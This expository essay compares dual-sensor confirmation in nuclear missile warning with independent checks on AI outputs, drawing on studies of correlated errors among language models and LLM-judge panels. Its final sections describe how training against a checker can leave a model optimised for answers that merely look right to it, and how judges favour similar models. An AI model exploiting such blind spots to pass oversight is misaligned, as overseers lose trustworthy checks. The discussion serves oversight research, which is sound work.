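A warning system can use one program to decide whether the infrared data shows an attack and another to decide whether the radar data does, then have an officer or a further program compare the answers. Alternatively, a single program can take the measurements from both sensors and calculate one score for how strongly they together point to an attack. This second method is a form of data fusion, the combining of measurements from several sensors into a single estimate.

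A system applies dual phenomenology if it raises an alarm only when both sensors indicate an attack. If the system fuses their data into a single score, neither sensor must be able to push that score over the alarm threshold alone.

### How one sensor can outweigh the other

A likelihood ratio measures how many times as probable a signal is during an attack as without one. Fusion software can multiply the ratios from independent sensors to combine their evidence. Taking base-10 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a ratio of 1,000 scores 3 and a ratio of one-tenth scores −1.

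In an invented example, the fused system raises an alarm at a total score of 6, enough to turn million-to-one odds against an attack into even odds. The system with separate verdicts needs a score of at least 3 from each sensor. Sunlight then reflects off a high cloud more brightly than the designers ever recorded, and the software scores the reflection at 7.5. The radar, which would detect 90 percent of real attacks, finds nothing and scores −1. The fused total is 6.5, so the system raises an alarm even though the software correctly counted the radar result as evidence against an attack. The system with separate verdicts raises no alarm, because the radar is four points below its threshold and a brighter reflection cannot make up the difference.

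| Event | Infrared score | Radar score | Fused score (alarm at 6) | Separate verdicts (3 from each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that both sensors detect clearly | 4 | 4 | 8, alarm | Confirmed |
| Dim missile with a good radar track | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5, alarm | Not confirmed |
| Very bright reflection, nothing on radar | 7.5 | −1 | 6.5, alarm | Not confirmed |
| Weak noise in both sensors | 1 | 1 | 2, no alarm | Not confirmed |
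| Simulated attack that enters both channels | 4 | 4 | 8, alarm | Confirmed |

The dim missile and the reflection both score 6.5, so an officer who sees only the fused score cannot tell them apart. Separate verdicts prevent the false alarm but fail to confirm the real missile. Neither design catches the simulated attack.

The mistake is in the scoring, not in adding the scores. If 7.5 were accurate, the signal would be about 30 million times more probable during an attack than without one, and an alarm would be right. But a sensor that occasionally produces a perfect imitation of an attack cannot supply that much evidence. If a fault or a freak reflection does so in one of every 100,000 moments without an attack, even the most convincing infrared signal should score no more than 5.

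Designers could therefore cap each sensor's contribution at 5. The reflection would then total 4 and raise no alarm, while the dim missile would still total 6.5. Because the threshold is 6, an alarm would need at least one point from each sensor. This is a weaker form of dual phenomenology that keeps much of the benefit of fusion. However, it works only if the designers know roughly how often a sensor produces perfect imitations, and such events are too rare to measure well. Requiring a separate detection from each sensor depends much less on that estimate.

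### What fusion does better

The theoretical case for fusion is strong. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no rule detects more real attacks at a given rate of false alarms than a threshold on the combined likelihood ratio. Separate verdicts discard information, because a sensor reading just below its threshold counts for no more than one that has detected nothing. But the lemma assumes that designers know how often each signal occurs with and without an attack. They have no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, and the most dangerous false alarms tend to come from causes that nobody anticipated.

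Fusion can also be faster. Suppose a submarine fires a missile near the coast, where a satellite and a radar can observe it during the same few minutes. If the satellite has reached 4.5 and the radar has reached 1.5 after its first few echoes, the fused system can already raise an alarm, while the system with separate verdicts waits for more echoes. For an ICBM this advantage mostly disappears, because any fused alarm before the missile enters the radar's view relies on infrared alone.

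Richter and Tom add that fusion limits the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor fails. If an enemy destroyed the radars, a fused system would keep producing scores, while a system that required both kinds of sensor to detect an attack could not confirm one. That is a benefit in a war, provided the officers who receive the scores know that they are based on only one kind of sensor.

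If ground software needs several sensors to agree before it issues a report, it is less likely to report a real explosion. Insiders in the American programme for detecting nuclear explosions call this problem "silent sensor syndrome", according to War on the Rocks. The article also describes a conflict of interest. Companies that supply the sensors sometimes help to engineer the whole system, and a rule that requires more sensors to agree gives the government a reason to buy more of them.

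### Fusion and AI in American missile warning

The United States already merges sensor data at more than one stage. The first stage combines data from the infrared satellites. The Space Force is replacing the software for this stage with a system called FORGE. It says that by early 2027 FORGE will support the squadron that keeps the round-the-clock strategic watch. FORGE will process data from all the current satellites and from the next generation in geosynchronous and polar orbits.

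This kind of merging is compatible with dual phenomenology, because combining infrared data with other infrared data still produces a single infrared result. But it makes a second satellite a weaker check on the first, because a flaw in the common software could affect both old and new satellites, even though their detectors differ.

Infrared and radar data are combined later, in a command-and-control system that Space Command runs. In a 2025 written question to Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, before he became head of Strategic Command, the Senate Armed Services Committee described this system as one that "fuses the data" from ground and space sensors (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). "Fuses" could mean that the software calculates a single score, or only that it matches reports of the same missile and displays them together. The 2011 instruction suggests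 the second meaning, since under it infrared and radar coverage are rated separately and a team at NORAD correlates the reports, but the software may have changed since then.

Correll also supported adding "non-traditional" sensors to the warning system, by which he presumably meant sensors outside the certified network. He argued that real-time data from more sources would make warnings more accurate. That is probably true, but a new source needs a long record before anyone can judge how much its reports should count in a fused score.

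Official statements about AI are much vaguer. Correll's answers on missile warning do not mention it. U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* describes the new software as "more automated" in its work with infrared sensors, which may mean only conventional automation. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, Correll listed AI and autonomous systems among the things the Pentagon was integrating when he spoke at Strategic Command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, but that list covered nuclear and conventional forces in general. Hayes writes that the warning system "no doubt" includes various AI applications, but names none.

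These statements show that American missile warning uses automation and some form of fusion, but leave open whether a machine-learning program judges if an attack is under way. Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear operations have for decades used an older kind of AI, in which software applies if-then rules that people have written. Such programs are predictable but often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be early users of machine learning for nuclear operations. That forecast seems less likely to hold now that the head of Strategic Command describes AI as part of modernisation.

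### China's early warning counterstrike

"Early warning counterstrike" is the Chinese term for launch on warning. American specialists disagree about how close China is to being ready for one. In official testimony to the House of Representatives, Gebara (2026) described a "policy shift" towards this posture and said China had probably loaded more than 100 missile silos. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) judged that China was probably adopting it. In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, Logan and Saunders (2025) found that China had the sensors, alerted missiles and command system for a rudimentary version, but did not appear to have made the change. The three assessments are consistent if China is moving towards the posture but does not yet operate it regularly.

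China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could require confirmation from both, but Richter and Tom judge, mostly from technical writing, that it probably does not. In one study, researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla in Xinjiang tried to make missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors. Papers from 2017 and 2018 used AI-assisted models to combine a missile's measured characteristics into one output.

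Other Chinese researchers have worked on making the infrared satellites themselves more reliable. A team that included members of the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied the radiation from sources in space that cause false alarms, and in 2020 published a review of ways to suppress them. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to tell real alarms from false ones, which would give leaders more time.

Richter and Tom connect this research to a wider emphasis on speed. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, stresses rapid response and missiles on high alert but hardly mentions false alarms. More recently, the director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Richter and Tom infer from this that China prefers technical solutions over procedures that would take time. They worry that officers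 under pressure would accept a high-confidence assessment from fused data without asking which sensors had detected the attack.

The inference is plausible but weak. American systems also fuse sensor data, and the United States still has a two-sensor rule, so papers on fusion are little evidence of whether China has one. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion and such a rule can coexist. They also interpret Chinese work on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as research for air and missile defence. Recognising a ballistic missile is useful for missile defence too, so some of the fusion papers may have nothing to do with a nuclear counterstrike.

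Three findings would count against their judgement:

- evidence that fused results only advise or support officers, who also check the individual sensors before reporting to leaders
- separate algorithms for each type of sensor, which would produce separate assessments
- more discussion of false alarms by political leaders

Richter and Tom find few of these signs in Chinese journals and debates, though there has been some discussion below the leadership level. In 2021 an expert writing in the PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Separate algorithms would be better evidence than discussion because they would show that engineers had built the system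 to produce two separate assessments, but a government would keep that sort of detail secret.

Richter and Tom say in their summary that China "likely lacks" the safeguard. Their conclusion, that this is difficult to assess with high confidence, is more cautious and easier to defend. Cheng does not settle how much verification China will require or how far its leaders will delegate authority. She also warns that Chinese doctrinal texts are scarce and that military writings do not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. But China restricts public discussion of nuclear weapons, so its leaders probably find published views at least acceptable.

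Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country is more likely to accept risky automation if it fears losing its ability to retaliate. China has had more reason to fear this than the United States or Russia, because it kept a small nuclear force for decades and has worried about American missile defences and precision weapons.

### What a human in the loop controls

In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden both affirmed that a human should remain "in the loop" in nuclear decision-making. Richter and Tom see this as a sign that both leaders recognised the need to guard against unauthorised use. Correll made a similar point in 2025, agreeing that only the US President should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

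These commitments cover the decision to use a weapon, but they do not require anyone to check how software arrived at the warning. If a bright reflection produced a fused score of 6.5 and an officer told the President that the system had high confidence in an attack, the President would still make the decision. That would satisfy the commitments, even though software had already selected and weighted the evidence.

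The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision. Read broadly, that promise covers missile warning, but it does not specify what the human has to check, and a later administration could drop it.

To protect the two-sensor rule, a commitment would have to cover the data. It could, for example, require the infrared and radar assessments to reach the President's advisers separately, each labelled with its source. Richter and Tom likewise argue that officers in command centres cannot apply dual phenomenology unless they can identify which sensor supplied the data. Hayes thinks American warning centres may already have staff who compare reports by hand. Strategic Command's instruction refers to "walkers", whom he takes to be staff who move between consoles to collect and reconcile reports.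 A walker can notice that one console shows an attack and another does not, but only if the consoles still show data from different sensors.

### Shared software, shared training data and intruders

Two physically separate channels can fail together if one program handles both, as the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed. Machine learning can also introduce the same flaw into both channels, even when they run on different computers.

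Training data can lead the infrared and radar programs to make the same mistake. No sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so programs have to learn to recognise one from test launches and simulations. If engineers train both programs with the same simulator, both can pick up its errors. For example, if every rocket that rises from a certain region in the simulator is hostile, both programs might classify a harmless space launch from that region as an attack, and they would agree because they were trained with the same simulator.

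The labels on real training data can create a less obvious link between the radar program and the satellites. To train the program, engineers need to know which past radar tracks came from missiles, and the satellite record is a convenient source. If the satellite software had misclassified some of those events, the radar program would learn to misclassify similar tracks in the same way. In service, it would then tend to confirm the satellite software's errors, even though it used only radar data.

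An adversary could also cause such errors deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues describe false inputs that make a neural network confidently misidentify what it is given, a weakness with no known solution when they wrote. In a fused system, such an input could give one sensor a score so large that it outweighs the other's, as with the very bright reflection. An input designed to fool the infrared program would probably not fool a separate radar program, which receives different measurements. But Horowitz and colleagues also describe data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a program learns from. This could affect both programs if they learned from the same collection.

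An intruder who breaks into a computer can bypass the sensors. Suppose each of two separately run systems has a 1 in 100 chance of intrusion per year. If the intrusions are independent, the chance that both systems are compromised in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If both install updates from one supplier, and the intruder has a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting those updates, the chance that both are compromised rises to at least 1 in 100.

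Keeping the two sensors' verdicts separate can make an attack harder to fake, because an intruder has to forge both verdicts, while one strong forged signal may be enough to fool a system that fuses them. But it can also make a real attack easier to hide, because suppressing either verdict prevents confirmation, whereas a fused system might still raise an alarm from the remaining sensor. The greater concern in War on the Rocks is hidden attacks. It describes enemies who lock officers out of their systems with repeated failed logins, or who stage false alarms so that officers become reluctant to report a real attack. Staged alarms could have this effect even if a second sensor exposed every one of them.

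The United States has some protection against these shared failures. Under the 2011 instruction, review boards control changes to the warning system's design and procedures, which should stop one site from introducing an untested change. However, if the boards approve a faulty update, central control can spread it to every site. Correll promised "comprehensive end-to-end testing" and wrote that cybersecurity "cannot be an afterthought" as the command system is modernised. The Space Force claims that its new infrared software can withstand the most sophisticated cyber-attacks, but outsiders cannot check this.

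Testers could look for hidden links by feeding a false attack into the infrared channel alone and checking whether the radar program's result changes. To find errors from shared training data, they would also need to give both programs records of the same harmless events, such as space launches from a new site, that neither had learned from. They would have to repeat these tests after every update, because retraining a program on new data can create a new link.

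## Independent checks on the outputs of AI systems

A satellite and a radar that both detect a missile measure different effects of the same object. When one language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, checks another's answer, both usually work from the same text and probably learned from much of the same data. The second model may catch the first one's mistakes, but it adds no new measurement.

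For an AI output, a second phenomenon would be evidence that depends on whether the output is correct and does not come from a model. For example, if a model writes a program to sort a list, someone can run the program and check whether the list comes out in order.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly wants decision-makers always to be able to check the conclusions of AI used in nuclear warning against independent sources, and it suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. Extending dual phenomenology to AI outputs in general is an inference from experiments that had other purposes.

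### Four checks ranked by independence

The table runs from the least independent check to the most independent.

| Check | What it shares with the original output | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | Model, training and input | Random slips |
| Give another model the same input | Input, and usually much of the training data | Errors peculiar to the first model |
| Give a model different evidence | Often some training data | Errors in the original input as well |
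| Run the code, verify the proof or take a measurement | Possibly the specification | Errors that models share |

Suppose an engineer's summary lists a 5-millimetre steel plate as 50 millimetres thick because of a typing error, and a model reports that figure. Asking the model again will produce the same answer, and so will asking any other model that reads the summary correctly. A model that reads the original drawing can expose the error, and measuring the plate would expose it even if the drawing were wrong too.

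A more independent check can be less accurate. A good second model may catch more errors than a careless test, but the errors that the test misses are less likely to be the ones that the first model tends to make.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Long before language models existed, software engineers found that different programmers can make the same errors. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority answer is used. The case for this method depends on the versions failing independently. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, two should then fail together on only one in a million.

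*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on a missile defence problem. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

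Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes without communicating. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees, and other students overlooked one of these cases. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

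Programs can also fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, and none fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, but two programs fail together on one in 10,000, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The experiment covered one small program, and 21 of the writers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of misdescribing it.

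Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million further inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometrical. To test whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

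Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419.

The groups that failed at least once averaged about 416 failures each, which suggests that nearly all of them failed because of the same fault. Eighteen of the programs had failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all eighteen had the shared fault, 5,406 groups would contain at least two programs with it, which is close to the 5,452 that failed. Voting removed most of the errors that only one program made, but it cannot remove an error shared by most of the programs in a group.

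### Shared errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models from one public leaderboard on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

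Buying models from two suppliers does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. Two models' wrong answers also matched more often when both models were more accurate, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One pair with no publicly stated connection, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to almost 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

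Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If the key marks a right answer as wrong, two accurate models will both give that answer and appear to share an error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are independent, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

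similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement accounts for the probability that each model gives to every option. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. The score is 0 when two models agree only as much as independent ones would, and positive when they agree more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar errors.

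In a newer study of programming, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 problems. In contrast to the findings of Goel and colleagues, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of the other models. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while many of a strong model's comparisons in the newer study were with weaker models, which often made simple errors that the strong ones avoided.

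In the programming study, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a majority vote among three programs would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, then measured how much of that improvement the vote achieved. It achieved 27 percent when all three programs came from one model and 44 percent when they came from at least two. Mixing prompts raised the figure only from 41 to 44 percent, so rewording the question is a weak check.

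No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for groups that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini. Choosing the best model may therefore give more reliable answers than taking a vote among several. A second model is still useful for flagging answers that need attention.

Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest sizes a problem allowed, where a user would particularly want a second opinion. Programs that failed in different ways could also share a cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake.

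### What agreement between two models is worth

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 20 percent of four-option questions incorrectly. In the first case, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, each picks a wrong option at random. In the second, each model is wrong on half the questions the other gets wrong, and when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60 percent of the time.

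| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 70% |
| Both wrong, same option | 1.3% | 6% |
| Both wrong, different options | 2.7% | 4% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 20% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 8% |

The last row is the number of questions on which both models choose the same wrong option, divided by the number on which they agree. This is 1.3 divided by 65.3 with independent errors and 6 divided by 76 with shared errors.

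Agreement is useful in both cases, because one model alone is wrong 20 percent of the time. But a user who wrongly assumed that the models' errors were independent would underestimate the risk of error in an agreed answer by a factor of about four.

Shared errors also make disagreement between models less effective at revealing mistakes. The second model gives a different answer for 93 percent of the first model's mistakes if their errors are independent, but for only 70 percent if their errors are shared. Users might not notice the difference, since models with shared errors disagree less often and so appear more trustworthy.

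The 60 percent figure comes from Kim and colleagues. The assumption that one model errs in half the cases where the other does is invented, but it implies a correlation of 0.375 between their errors, and studies of models as judges have found correlations of about this size. Independent errors would have a correlation of 0, and a correlation of 1 would mean that both models always err on the same questions.

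### Panels of judges

Developers often use language models as judges to score the outputs of other models, sometimes using several to offset each one's biases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 items, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39.

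A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, it is:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine judges with a correlation (*φ*) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same sort hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

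In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. With that correlation, about 6 percent of the agreed answers in the illustrative example would be wrong. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. This supports the earlier finding that better models share more errors, at least when they act as judges.

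A unanimous panel can still be wrong quite often. In Kohli's study, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9 percent of those. He calculated that unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than majority verdicts overall, which were right on only 72 percent of items. But requiring unanimity would have discarded about 430 correct majority verdicts, much as requiring two sensors can leave a real attack unconfirmed.

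These figures may overstate the judges' errors. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. People's errors overlapped too, but less. By the same formula, human annotators were worth 5.8 independent votes on these items, presumably for a panel of the same size.

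Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark, without an answer key, the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

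Kim and colleagues describe a cause of such errors. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. It also marks down a better model for correctly answering questions that the judge would have got wrong.

Using a different type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that their errors overlapped. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence. Possible causes include shared habits from training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard, but the data were not sufficient to separate them.

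### Different evidence and checks outside any model

All these experiments gave the models the same questions, so they don't directly measure how much different evidence helps. Different evidence ranks above a second model because an error in the input can mislead every model that receives it, even one that reasons perfectly.

Two pieces of evidence can also come from the same source. If two news reports repeat one agency's mistake, giving each report to a different model will produce a false confirmation. An article in War on the Rocks discusses an algorithm that could offer leaders evidence that a nuclear alert was a false alarm. The algorithm would be an independent check only if it used evidence that had not contributed to the alert.

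Running a program checks the code without trusting any model's opinion of it, but the strength of the evidence depends on the tests. Every program in the 1986 experiment passed 200 random tests, yet the worst later failed 9,656 times in a million. A program with that failure rate has about a 14 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, and one that fails 300 times in a million has about a 94 percent chance.

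Tests are less independent if the same model writes both the tests and the program, because it can make the same mistake in both. Nogueira and colleagues avoided this by generating test inputs with a model outside the study and taking the correct outputs from human-written programs.

A shared specification can still cause errors. Ron and colleagues found that the original instructions did not specify how programs should compare certain angles. Programs written by one Gemini model used a different method from the reference program and failed on borderline cases, even though the two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic. It is debatable whether the model or the specification was at fault. Researchers have often suggested that a common specification contributes to shared errors, but Shape of Code reports no known published study that measures this.

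A proof checker is a program that verifies every logical step of a formal proof, so it can catch faulty reasoning that several models accept. But it cannot check whether the formal statement being proved means what the user intended.

Physical measurement comes closest to dual phenomenology. If a model predicts that a new alloy will bear a certain load, engineers can load a sample until it breaks. The result depends on the metal and the testing machine, neither of which depends on the model's training. But such tests take time and money, and the result, like a radar track, may arrive too late for the decision.

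### Where the comparison with missile warning fails

Two kinds of sensor can confirm a missile attack because missiles both give off heat and reflect radio waves. Many AI outputs have no comparable second effect to check. No instrument can measure whether a summary has the right emphasis, and nobody can check a forecast for 2040 against events until then. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched jobs. They had to use human ratings as the standard, which they acknowledged was subjective. A human rater may have different biases from a model, but the human rating is still an opinion based on the same résumé.

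Users can sometimes check parts of an AI system's output. For example, they can compare a summary's quotations with the original and recalculate its totals, so they rely less on judgement. But a summary can pass these checks and still be misleading because of what it leaves out.

Hardware and software also differ in how they fail. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts physical wear, which can make hardware parts fail independently, with design faults, which may affect several versions of a program. A second copy of a language model, like a second radar of the same design, protects against a breakdown in the first, but it has the same learned flaws.

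Missile warning also has a relatively safe response when its sensors disagree, which is not to launch. Some civil systems do too, such as the Swedish railway signals Knight and Leveson describe, which turned red if two programs gave different results. In the illustrative example with shared errors, the models disagree on 24 percent of questions, and somebody has to settle those or leave them unanswered. If the question is how to treat a patient, leaving it unanswered may do harm.

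Independence is hard to establish for AI models, as it is for sensors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes AI judges share. This works for common errors, but showing with 95 percent confidence that shared errors affect fewer than one case in a million would take about three million examples with no shared errors. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable.

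The most serious difference may be that a model can adapt to its checker. If developers train a model to satisfy a particular checker, they remove the errors that the checker catches and leave those that it misses. An attacker can also try to evade sensors, but the natural causes of false alarms, such as reflected sunlight, do not change in response to the sensors.

Suppose a model gives 500 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A checker catches 70 of the errors and accepts all the correct answers, which reduces the error rate from 20 percent to about 7 percent among the answers it accepts. Training then removes 60 of the 70 errors that the checker can catch and none of the 30 that it misses. The model now makes 40 errors, but the checker catches only ten of them, so it reduces the error rate from 8 percent to about 6 percent. The number of missed errors could even rise if training rewards answers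 that merely look right to the checker.

Ordinary testing can have a milder form of this effect. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests tend to remove the mistakes peculiar to one program, so the faults that remain are more often shared. They gave each program a different set of acceptance tests because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

Using a judge to choose between models can reduce its independence, even if it plays no part in training them. Judges favour models with similar errors, so a developer who releases the model a judge scores highest will tend to release one that shares the judge's mistakes. Developers could limit this by keeping some tests and judges out of both training and selection, but these checks would become a little less independent each time developers used the results to change the model.
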